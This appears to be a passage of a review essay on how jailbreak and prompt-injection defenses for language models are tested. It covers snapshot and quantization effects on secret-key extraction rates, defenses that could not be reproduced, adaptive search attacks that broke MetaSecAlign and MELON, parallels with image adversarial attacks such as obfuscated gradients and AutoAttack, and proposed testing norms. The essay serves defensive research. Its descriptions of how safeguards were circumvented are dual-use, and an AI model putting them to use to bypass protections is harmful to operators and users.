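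A model can also change without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues, who found that most papers don't identify their models precisely, tested how much the missing details could matter. They gave each model a key, told it to keep the key secret, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6 percent of attempts, and the January 2024 snapshot in 16.1 percent.

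If a team measured the undefended ASR on the January snapshot and then tested its defense on the November one, it would credit the defense with cutting the ASR by 71 percent, even if the defense did nothing. This could happen by accident if the team compares its own results with a figure copied from an earlier paper in which the model is listed only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo".

The two GPT-4 snapshots differed less, with ASRs of 9.6 and 8.1 percent, a gap small enough to be due to chance. These models are all old, and their particular rates matter little now. But companies still update their models, and the experiment shows that an update can more than triple an ASR while the model's name stays the same.

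The same problem affects defenses and judges that are themselves language models. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published detector of hateful tweets whose designers had specified the model only as GPT-4. The detector caught 82 percent of the hateful tweets with one snapshot of GPT-4 but only 41 percent with another, because the second applied a stricter definition of hate. An injection filter built on a company's model could also lose half its detections if the snapshot changed.

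Compression can have a similar effect on open models. Evertz and colleagues repeated the secret-key test on quantized copies from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke. Quantizing a model to fewer bits compresses it more.

| Model and supplier | ASR, 2-bit (%) | ASR, 4-bit (%) | ASR, 8-bit (%) | ASR, uncompressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 19.4 |
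| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9 | 29.6 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 21.2 |

Evertz and colleagues observe that heavily compressed models seem more vulnerable. This is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's 2-bit copy of Llama 2 was the most resistant version of that model, perhaps because compression damaged it so much that it had trouble repeating a key correctly. Readers therefore can't correct for compression by assuming that it always makes a model less safe. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama from different suppliers had ASRs of 15.5 and 58.2 percent, so even a paper that states the number of bits may not give enough detail to reproduce its result.

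### Defenses that others couldn't reproduce

No study has tried to reproduce defenses on the scale of *Jailbreak Foundry*, but some individual attempts to reproduce them have failed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wanted to compare their Sanitizer with MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL on AgentDojo. They couldn't completely reproduce the published results of any of the three, so they copied the numbers from the original papers and marked these defenses as "non-replicable baselines".

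That label is too strong if it suggests the results are false or the code can't run. Nasr and colleagues had MELON's implementation and attacked it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves attacked a version of PromptArmor in their three-stage test and reached an attack success rate of 75.5 percent. But if they couldn't match PromptArmor's published performance, their version may have been weaker than the original, which may explain some of the 75.5 percent.

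Copying numbers from other papers is honest if disclosed, but it makes a comparison unreliable. Bhagwatkar and colleagues copied a figure of 54.5 percent for the share of tasks that CaMeL completes under attack, well below the 69.2 percent for their own Sanitizer. Narisetty and colleagues, comparing the same kind of defense, gave CaMeL's figure as 77 percent. The figures probably come from different agent models or versions of CaMeL. Depending on which one a paper copies, CaMeL looks either much less useful than the Sanitizer or somewhat more useful.

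### Attack code that stays private

People who test defenses also need other people's attacks, and the strongest are often unavailable. Kurakin and colleagues write that almost none of the published adaptive attackers can be rerun when a new frontier model comes out, because most teams share neither their code nor their attacking models. Prompt Siren, from researchers at Meta, was the only open tool they found that they could rerun.

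The evaluators ran Prompt Siren on the same 80 AgentDojo cases as their own private attacker. Prompt Siren succeeded in 2 cases and the private attacker in 6. With so few successes, the difference could easily be chance, so this isn't good evidence that the private attacker is stronger. Letting Prompt Siren take more turns didn't seem to help.

Without shared attackers, it is hard to measure progress over time. Suppose one team's private attacker broke 90 percent of cases on last year's model, and a different team's attacker breaks 10 percent on this year's. The new model may be safer or the new attacker may be weaker, and nobody outside the first team can run the old attacker to find out. Derya and Sunar had the same problem with the adaptive attack that JBShield's designers had used.

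### Openness and misuse

Kurakin and colleagues consider the fear of misuse legitimate, and *Jailbreak Foundry* gives some support for it. The JAIL-CON-CIT attack came out in October 2025 and worked almost every time on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released the following month. Its published code could therefore have helped someone attack a newer model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system might make misuse easier, because it turns a description of an attack into a program that anyone can run at scale.

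The same system also weakens the case for publishing a method while withholding its code. Its agents rebuilt eight attacks from the text alone, with success rates only slightly below the published ones on average. A determined attacker with a good coding model could do this too. Withholding code is more effective for complicated attacks such as GTA, where rebuilding from the text roughly halved the success rate. It is probably most effective for trained attack models such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, because a paper doesn't contain the model's weights and someone would have to pay for the training again.

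Secrecy also hinders researchers more than it hinders criminals. Any attack that works is enough for a criminal, who can modify a rebuilt version until it does. But a fair comparison of two defenses requires testing both with the same attack, and using a copy that is 15 points weaker on one of them can reverse the result.

As a compromise, a committee could privately confirm that a dangerous attack works as described. Under secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, authors who can't publish their artifacts may still apply for the Functional and Reproduced badges. USENIX's *WOOT '26 Call for Artifacts*, for a workshop on offensive security, also allows a committee to award each badge independently. Private review would make the paper more credible, but other teams still couldn't test the attack on new defenses.

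Some researchers release all their materials. Xu and colleagues, for example, put the code for their jailbreak study in a public archive, including at least 13 attacks and 5 defenses. Many of the attacks were already public, so releasing the code probably adds little risk, and it lets other teams test new defenses in the same framework.

The risk of misuse is a much weaker reason for keeping a defense's code private, because by Kerckhoffs's principle a sound defense shouldn't depend on secrecy. Yet 34 of the 88 defense studies that Correia and colleagues surveyed released no code. Some teams may have had commercial reasons or not wanted the extra work of preparing code for others to use. Anyone who wants to attack those defenses has to rebuild them first, and if the attack succeeds, the designers can reply that the copy was wrong.

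## Comparison with defenses against adversarial examples

Researchers who defend image classifiers encountered many of these problems first. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Three times between 2017 and 2020, researchers collected a set of published defenses, tailored an attack to each one, and broke most or all of them.

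Most of these papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them slightly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small color pictures of ten kinds of object, the usual limit is a change of 8/255 (about 3 percent) of the full range for each color value. Most people wouldn't notice a change that small.

### Ten detectors

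*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know there was a detector, the second knew how it was trained but couldn't see the trained detector, and the third knew everything about it.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported, even against the attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector had caught 99 percent of adversarial images made with simpler methods, but it caught 81 percent of those made with the stronger attack and also flagged 28 percent of ordinary images. The fully informed attacker got past all ten detectors.

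One detector's failure resembles that of injection filters that react to words such as "ignore". The detector looked for unusual statistical patterns in pictures of handwritten digits. Adversarial digits had these patterns because the attacks left faint marks on the border, which is almost always blank in normal pictures from that dataset. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 normal and adversarial pictures did not differ in these patterns.

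The most effective detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied too much. It still caught 60 percent of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then rewrote the attack to fool several random versions of the classifier at once, and it succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have made the same mistake as JBShield's designers. The detector did make the attack harder, since on CIFAR-10 the changes to the images had to be about five times as large, though they were still invisible.

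### How a defense can hide the attack's signal

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients.

The usual white-box attack on a classifier starts from a function *L* that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient of *L* tells the attacker, for each color value in the image, whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the error. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

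*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + α × sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ))).

Here *x*ₖ is the image after *k* steps, α is the step size, and "clip" pulls back any color value that has gone past the limit. Against an undefended classifier, this method nearly always finds an image that the classifier gets wrong.

A defense can make the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier any less vulnerable. For example, a made-up classifier takes a single brightness value between 0 and 1 and answers "cat" below 0.55 and "dog" above it. The defense first rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth, so a cat picture with brightness 0.52 becomes 0.5, and the classifier correctly answers "cat". If the attacker changes 0.52 by a tiny amount, it still rounds to 0.5 and the classifier's error stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, PGD never moves, and the tester reports that the attack failed. But if the attacker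 may change the brightness by up to 0.04, they can raise it to 0.56. That rounds to 0.6 and the classifier answers "dog", so there is an adversarial example that PGD missed.

Athalye and colleagues got around this by ignoring the rounding when they computed the gradient but keeping it when they checked the classifier's answer. In the invented example, the gradient then points toward higher brightness, and the attack soon reaches 0.56. This works because rounding changes the value so little that the gradient's direction stays roughly right.

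Other defenses obfuscated the gradient with randomness, so that a gradient computed for one random draw was misleading for the next. One resized and padded each image at random. Its designers said that attacking a larger set of the random choices at once was "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A few defenses put the image through so many successive calculations that the gradient became almost zero or extremely large.

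Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defenses that obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh. The other two defenses used adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the classifier during training and teaches it the right labels for them. They couldn't refute either paper's claims. The stronger of the two still labeled 47 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

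Obfuscated gradients can also weaken adversarial training. Thermometer encoding, which turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, had a reported robust accuracy of 80 percent when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30 percent, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone, because the classifier had trained against a weak attack. The original paper's results included a warning sign, since a black-box attack lowered accuracy to 67 percent while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80 percent. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well.

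When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on an image classifier, it suggests that the white-box test is broken. This can happen with language models even without a defense, as when the black-box method TAP beat the white-box method GCG on AgentDojo. Gradients are often a poor guide to which words to change, even when no defense hides them.

### Thirteen defenses, most with adaptive tests

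In response to these results, more defense papers began testing with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got around all thirteen. For most of them, they reduced the accuracy to that of a classifier without the defense.

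Tramèr and colleagues broke these defenses with known techniques, so they blame the original tests' failures on poor method, not on a lack of tools. Researchers had often tested a defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. A less obvious mistake involved a defense that used a separate detector for each class of object. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' attack tried to fool the detectors for every incorrect class, when it only had to fool the detector for the class the classifier chose. An attack with the correct goal lowered robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent in one version of the defense and from 55 to 37 percent in another.

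Another paper's adaptive attack tried to achieve four goals at once, and its code for PGD left out the "sign" in the formula above, which undermined the paper's tests. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a problem because two variants of the attack, whose success rates normally differ by a few percentage points, had succeeded 8.5 and 32 percent of the time. Their simpler attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without setting off the detector.

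### A guide and a standard attack

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues was meant to prevent such mistakes. According to the summary in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), it recommends stating a threat model, using adaptive attacks, and running checks such as testing with random noise, choosing the attack settings that work best, and trying the defense on data other than images. The guide gave authors and reviewers a shared checklist, but authors still had to design a good attack themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even papers that tried to follow the guide could overestimate robustness.

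Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which anyone can run without choosing settings. It combines four attacks and counts the defense as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with large steps and check progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search, so it can still work when a defense hides the gradient.

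The two versions of PGD also measure error differently. The usual measure, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the classifier assigns to the right answer. If its scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, that probability is about 87 percent. If we multiply the scores by 100, the classifier gives the same answers, but the probability is so close to 100 percent that a computer may round the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative avoids this:

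DLR = −(score of the right class − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, this gives −2/4 = −0.5. For scores of 500, 300 and 100, it gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. A defense can no longer stop the attack just by scaling up the scores.

Results on three of the tested CIFAR-10 models show why it helps to combine attacks. The figures are robust accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

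| Model | Original paper (%) | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, DLR (%) | FAB (%) | Square Attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only the cross-entropy version of the attack on Pang and colleagues' model would have reported a robust accuracy of 89.5 percent instead of zero. AutoAttack was run on 49 models without random components, and for 48 of them it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. For the one model where AutoAttack did not find a lower figure, its result was within 0.03 points of the original.

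AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Xiao and colleagues designed the k-Winners-Take-All defense to make gradients useless to attackers, which probably explains why AutoAttack's black-box attack did best against it. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient from 20,000 random changes to each image and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16 percent, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 18.5 percent. They warn that someone can always build a weak defense that stops a particular attack. A researcher could do this unintentionally by adjusting a defense until AutoAttack fails.

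### The leaderboard and the proofs

RobustBench ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run the attack themselves, with the same limits on image changes for every entry in a category. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable. Outsiders can also submit stronger attacks, which lower a model's listed accuracy if they work. By 2021 RobustBench had more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 of the models for download.

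To keep its results reliable, the RobustBench benchmark excluded three types of defense: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those with random components, and those that run an optimization while classifying an image. AutoAttack, the set of attacks it uses, also can't be applied directly to detectors. Image researchers therefore never got an easy-to-run standard test for detectors, which are the closest equivalent of the filters that many companies put in front of language models.

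The leaderboard made progress measurable and showed that it was limited. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 classified 92.2 percent of unaltered images correctly, but only 66.6 percent of attacked ones. The site lists both ordinary and robust accuracy but, as *VanillaBench* (2026) points out, has no undefended models for comparison. *VanillaBench* adds them and finds that newer defenses lose less accuracy than early ones did, although the loss is still substantial, particularly on harder datasets.

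Certified defenses come with a proof that no change within a set limit can alter the classifier's answer on a given image. One method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the original image can't alter the result.

A proof gives a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. For one model trained on handwritten digits, a proof and AutoAttack together placed robust accuracy between 93.32 and 93.96 percent. The original paper's attack had given a looser upper limit of 96.38 percent. None of the published jailbreak tests of language models described above is nearly this precise. But the two limits are often far apart, and Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defenses couldn't yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when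 the attacker could make large changes.

A certificate also covers only the kind of change its proof considers. A proof for small changes to color values gives no guarantee against an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on a road sign. RobustBench's rankings have the same limitation. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient.

### The two literatures side by side

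| | Adversarial examples for image classifiers | Jailbreaks and prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The classifier gives the wrong label | Jailbreak: a person or model judges the answer harmful. Injection: the agent does what the attacker wanted, which code can often check |
| Limit on the attacker | Usually a maximum change to each image | Usually none on the wording; sometimes a limit on queries |
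| Best automatic attack | Cheap, and reliable for most of the defenses that RobustBench accepts | Expensive, and much weaker or stronger depending on the attacking model |
| Role of people | They design the attack, and a program finds the altered images | They also write successful attacks themselves |
| Shared standard | A standard attack, fixed limits and a leaderboard | Shared test cases, but no standard adaptive attack |
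| Proofs | Available for small changes | None for a model's answers in general; some designs guarantee limits on an agent's actions |
| False positives and lost usefulness | Ordinary accuracy appears next to robust accuracy; detectors need a separate false positive rate | Many papers omit them, and no single test covers everything a model is used for |

The entry on false positives makes the older field look slightly better than it was. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to ask authors to report more than a detector's overall accuracy. They recommended reporting at least the share of attacks a detector catches when it flags 1 percent of ordinary images. A common false positive rate would also make injection detectors easier to compare, although 1 percent is far too high for an agent that reads thousands of documents.

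Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the newer problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image so that its correct label stays the same. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the correct label. A dangerous answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the user typed, so the input has no natural limit and the space to search is enormous. Testers must also decide whether trivial cases count, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied.

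Harm has no formal definition either, so researchers use another model to recognize it. An earlier workshop version of the argument, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describes the extreme case of a defense that uses the benchmark's own judge to block answers. That defense would get a perfect score even if the judge missed most of the harmful answers. The test of the output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks had a similar flaw.

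These arguments are stronger for jailbreaks than for injections. Rando and colleagues say that success is hard to define for both, but also that an injection's goal is often clear and easy to check. The difficulties with injections are mostly that attackers can word them in unlimited ways and that realistic environments take a lot of work to build.

One objection is that language-model researchers are working on the real problem. Image researchers knew that small changes to color values were a simplification, and chose them because they were hard enough to be interesting and easy to measure. Researchers could define similar exercises for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length. The results would be easier to compare, but researchers would learn little from them about attackers who can write as much as they like.

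### The claim that practice is worse than a decade ago

Nasr and colleagues write that the adaptive testing of language-model defenses is "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses was a decade earlier. They mean in particular that authors run generic attacks without adapting them. Evidence from the re-evaluations and from Correia and colleagues' survey allows a rough check:

| Group of defenses | Adaptive tests by the designers | Code |
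|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors, 2017 | Close to none | 3 of 10 released it |
| Nine image defenses, 2018 | About a third | 4 of 9 released all of it |
| Thirteen image defenses, 2020 | Nearly all | All 13 released it or sent it on request |
| 88 language-model defenses, up to 2025 | Not counted | 54 of 88 released at least some |

Even in 2017, almost no image defense had an adaptive test. Data Sentinel, JBShield and Progent were all tested adaptively by their designers, so by that measure practice can't be strictly worse than it was in 2015, a decade before Nasr and colleagues' paper. Code is also more widely available than it was for the 2017 detectors. The comparison with 2020 is much less favorable, because adaptive tests were normal for image defenses by then, while most of the language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had been tested mainly with fixed prompts or generic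 optimizers. The groups of defenses are small, apart from the last, and the researchers chose them in different ways, so only the large differences mean much.

In one respect, even the simple attacks that image researchers used in 2017 were a stronger test than a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Those attacks ignored the detector, but they computed a new change for each image from the classifier's gradients. A fixed list of prompts adapts to neither the defense nor the model behind it.

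The re-evaluations of image defenses don't suggest that better testing alone would make language-model defenses robust. Nearly all of the thirteen defenses re-evaluated in 2020 had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and all thirteen were broken. Testing had improved since 2017, when a stronger standard attack was often enough to break a defense. By 2020, breaking one often required finding a subtle error in the original paper's attack. But the only image defenses that repeatedly withstood re-evaluation were adversarial training and methods with proofs of robustness. Both depend on a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, and attackers on language models don't have that limit.

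### Why the older methods don't transfer easily

AutoAttack takes little enough computation to run on every entry in a leaderboard. It needs at most about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries per image, on classifiers much smaller than a language model. GCG takes far more computation per request, so a university group that skips such a test may be short of money rather than careless. However, Nasr and colleagues' search attack typically needed only a few dozen queries.

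The targets also change faster for language models. Image researchers tested new attacks on the same two adversarially trained models for years, so they could tell whether a higher success rate came from a better attack or a weaker target, although Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become too closely fitted to those models. A language-model defense may be out of date within months because the company has replaced the model behind it, and the operator may no longer care about the result by the time someone finishes a careful attack on the old system.

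The most promising defenses for agents have no close counterpart in image classification. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the classifier gives the wrong label, but an agent can follow a malicious instruction and still do no harm if ordinary code blocks the payment it tries to make. Systems such as CaMeL and Progent rely on this kind of check, so the failure of image defenses is weak evidence against them. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of protection have benefits but worry that complicated, secret systems are harder for outsiders to test. They also think there has been much less progress against the worst attacks than against typical ones.

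### Attacks that adapt by themselves

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could thoroughly evaluate a defense, because someone has to understand the design and find its weak point. AutoAttack, for example, runs the same four attacks on every defense. Language models can now do some of the work that previously needed a person. Nasr and colleagues based their search attack on early results with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the best ones. Given the paper and code for the defense MELON, their attacking model could find a way around it.

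In that study, people working together still did better than the search. Rando and colleagues also say that people find stronger attacks than programs do. That was a reasonable summary of the evidence in early 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-Red has since outdone human contestants in one set of injection scenarios. Attacking models of this kind could give researchers a strong test that doesn't depend on the tester's skill, as AutoAttack did for image classifiers. They could also be stronger tests than AutoAttack, because they can adapt to each defense. But AutoAttack is public, takes little compute and keeps the same settings, while the strongest attacking models are mostly private and newer ones soon replace them.

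## Which norms would make a robustness claim trustworthy

Several groups have proposed rules for testing defenses. Nasr and colleagues mainly want stronger attackers, including human ones. Jia and colleagues want varied tasks, adaptive attacks and error rates measured at the threshold a detector will use in practice. Evertz and colleagues focus on documentation. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues wrote a protocol for testing defenses that enforce rules outside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives companies that release models guidance on measures against misuse by users, so it applies more to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

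These proposals overlap and amount to about nine norms. Authors could formally meet any of them and still learn little about their defense.

| Norm | A failure it would have caught | Main cost | Compliance in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written threat model | MELON did worse once the attacker had read its design | A few paragraphs | Assume away every attacker who might succeed |
| Adaptive attack with a stated budget | StruQ failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tested | Weeks of work, and computation | Run a feeble attack and call it adaptive |
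| Success plotted against budget | Gemini 4 Argon's attack success rate (ASR) against itself rose from 13 to 34 percent with more queries | Almost nothing if the tester keeps logs | End the curve while it is still low |
| Human testers who know the design | People broke all 29 scenarios, an automated search 69 percent | Prize money and organization | Hire a few novices for an afternoon |
| False positive rate (FPR) and utility on realistic harmless inputs | A detector stopped every attack on τ-bench and nearly all the work | Realistic text is often private | Choose easy harmless inputs |
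| Exact model versions | Two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed a key in 4.6 and 16.1 percent of attempts | A line or two | Identify the agent's version but not the judge's |
| Released code or controlled access | Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce three rival defenses | Packaging, and some risk of misuse | Release code that doesn't run |
| Independent re-attack | JBShield's ASR went from 0 to 53 percent | Other people's time | Choose a tester with a reason to be lenient |
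| Claims no wider than the test | Progent's low ASR on AgentDojo didn't carry over to command-line agents | A less impressive abstract | State the limits where few people will read them |

### Norms about the attacker

The AI Security Institute wants developers to start by turning their policies into requirements. If a policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the matching requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The requirement should also specify which attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them. Testers can show that a safeguard fails such a requirement, whereas a policy only sets rules for users.

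Narisetty and colleagues define a more specific threat model. Their attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the whole design and can keep revising the attack, but can't change the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. Their protocol requires tests with optimized text, false claims about where data came from, messages that persuade the user to approve an action, and probes for indirect leaks. Even they tried only one hand-written attack on Progent, so the full protocol is evidently a lot of work.

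Jia and colleagues ask researchers to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to their defense. Outsiders can't easily judge effort, but they can check whether the attack works with the defense switched off, which the Progent trial didn't report. Narisetty and colleagues ran a related check. When every attack in AgentDojo's office workspace failed, they asked the agent directly to carry out the attacker's six goals. It could complete only three, so the failed attacks on the other three are no evidence of resistance.

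A tester who has run an attack at its full budget can use the logs to plot its success rate against budget. Narisetty and colleagues quote figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker's success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Readers couldn't have calculated the last figure from the first, because treating the attempts as independent would give 99 percent. The curve also shows when more queries stop helping. The success rate of the search attack by Nasr and colleagues usually leveled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

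The same team recommends that companies tell human testers about every defense in the system. In its own competition, however, contestants saw a pseudonym instead of the model's name and weren't told that a defense might be running. Informed contestants would probably have done better, but we can't tell from the competition by how much. The prizes averaged $500 for each of the 40 challenges. Nasr and colleagues suggest that university researchers take the cheaper step of spending some time attacking their own defenses by hand. Besides released code, they ask for an easy way for outsiders to type attacks into the defended system.

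### Norms about the rest of the test

Nasr and colleagues tested several filters with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard was the hardest to bypass, but it cut the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed when there was no attack from 74 to 39 percent. PromptGuard, which was much easier to bypass, cut that share only to 72 percent.

Defenses that enforce rules in code need other measures as well. The protocol by Narisetty and colleagues counts the extra computation and how often the system asks the user to approve an action, since each request interrupts the user and gives an attacker a chance to trick them. In their trial, adding Progent to the agent increased model calls per task about 15-fold and reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent.

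Evertz and colleagues want papers to report each model's prompt format and generation settings. For a company's model, they also want the version identifier, date and means of access, and for an open model, the exact copy and quantization level. These details matter for every model in the test, including any language model that judges the results. Researchers should also check a meaningful sample of such a judge's verdicts by hand.

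Suppliers can also help by publishing results for both versions when they update a model and identifying the change, as Microsoft did with its small open model Phi-3 mini. A version number is much less useful once the company has withdrawn the model it refers to.

### MetaSecAlign's 2 percent

*Meta SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, July 2025) presented an open model with "state-of-the-art robustness against prompt injection attacks". The model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, trained on about 19,000 examples with a stray instruction in the data to prefer answers that ignored the instruction. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.1 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for the original model.

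The paper followed several of the norms. It described the attacker's position, measured usefulness on nine benchmarks, and released the code and the model. On AgentDojo, the trained model completed 77.3 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 56.7 percent for the original.

It lacked a strong attacker. All 949 AgentDojo cases used the same fixed message, which the researchers chose because it had the highest ASR on the benchmark's leaderboard. The original model already resisted that message 86 percent of the time, so the training had little room to show an effect. The researchers also repeated the user's request after each tool result for both models, so the 2.1 percent is the result for MetaSecAlign combined with sandwiching.

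Chen and colleagues knew about the main weakness. Their section on limitations says that they used only attacks without optimization, and that they suspected optimized attacks would succeed substantially more often. The abstract doesn't mention this. A claim that matched the evidence available in July 2025 would read something like this:

When the user's request was repeated after each tool result, MetaSecAlign called the attacker's tool in 2.1 percent of 949 AgentDojo cases, compared with 14.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The attacker used one fixed message, written before the defense existed. Nobody has tested attacks optimized against this model, and they may succeed far more often.

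About 20 attacks succeeded, so if the cases were independent, the true rate for that message would probably be between 1.4 and 3.2 percent.

By October, Nasr and colleagues had attacked the released model. Their results with sandwiching come closest to the original conditions:

| Model, with sandwiching | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | ASR, fixed message (%) | ASR, search (%) | Median queries per successful search |
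|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6 | 25 | 100 | 17 |
| MetaSecAlign | 79.4 | 4 | 99 | 37 |

The attack columns cover 80 cases, so 4 percent is about three successes, which is roughly consistent with the published 2.1 percent. The share of ordinary tasks completed is also close to the original figure. The published measurements therefore held up, but the claim of robustness failed almost completely. The training roughly doubled the number of queries the attacker needed, a real but small effect.

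### Which norms have changed results

Testing with adaptive attacks is the norm with the strongest evidence. In the MetaSecAlign comparison, only the attacker changed, while the model and the 80 cases stayed the same. Tests that scored the same attack at several budget limits provide similar evidence for reporting the budget, and the secret-key test on different snapshots does so for naming the exact model. Measuring usefulness has changed which defenses look worth using, although it doesn't change the attack success rate (ASR).

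The evidence for releasing code is more mixed. Access to the original code clearly improved reproductions of some jailbreak attacks, particularly complicated ones. The evidence for defenses is mainly individual cases. MetaSecAlign's release let outsiders test the actual model, but Nasr and colleagues also broke Google's Model Armor, which is proprietary. Access to a working system can therefore be enough to attack it, though it doesn't let outsiders examine the weights.

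Independent attackers have overturned many results, but they usually also had better methods. Separating the effect of independence from that of better methods would require giving a defense's designers and outsiders the same budget and comparing what they find. The case for telling human testers how a defense works also rests mostly on argument rather than experiments. The closest evidence is that the automated search did better against MELON after it was given a description of the defense.

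The case for written threat models and narrow claims also rests on argument, though the argument is good. Without them, a reader can't tell which attackers a measurement covers, even though they don't change the measurement itself.

This evidence shows that better tests give different results, but not that requiring them would produce better defenses, or even better papers. Image defenses kept failing after adaptive tests became normal, and the share of papers that released code did not clearly rise after USENIX Security introduced its artifact committee.

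### Objections to stricter tests

**Universities can afford some strong attacks, though not all.** The reinforcement learning attacks by Nasr and colleagues started from a private model with no safety training, which few university groups could get. But their search attack builds on open-source software, and they didn't tune its settings. Jia and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. To save computation, they used GCG on only 75 cases, which was enough to show that StruQ fails.

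Showing that a defense holds takes far more queries than showing that it fails. If no attack succeeds, testing 80 cases with 800 queries each takes 64,000 queries, while a weak defense fails after a few dozen per case. Stopping at 200 queries per case would cut the total to 16,000 and probably miss few successes, given where the search usually leveled off. A group that can't run even that many queries can still publish, but it should make a weaker claim.

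A partial defense can be useful even if it fails worst-case tests. The norms cover what papers report and set no pass mark, so they don't rule such defenses out. Nasr and colleagues say that a defense can't be considered robust if any adaptive attack of the same general type as theirs beats it, yet they still recommend filters against unsophisticated attackers. A paper could report, for example, that a filter stops most copied attacks and delays a determined attacker by 20 queries.

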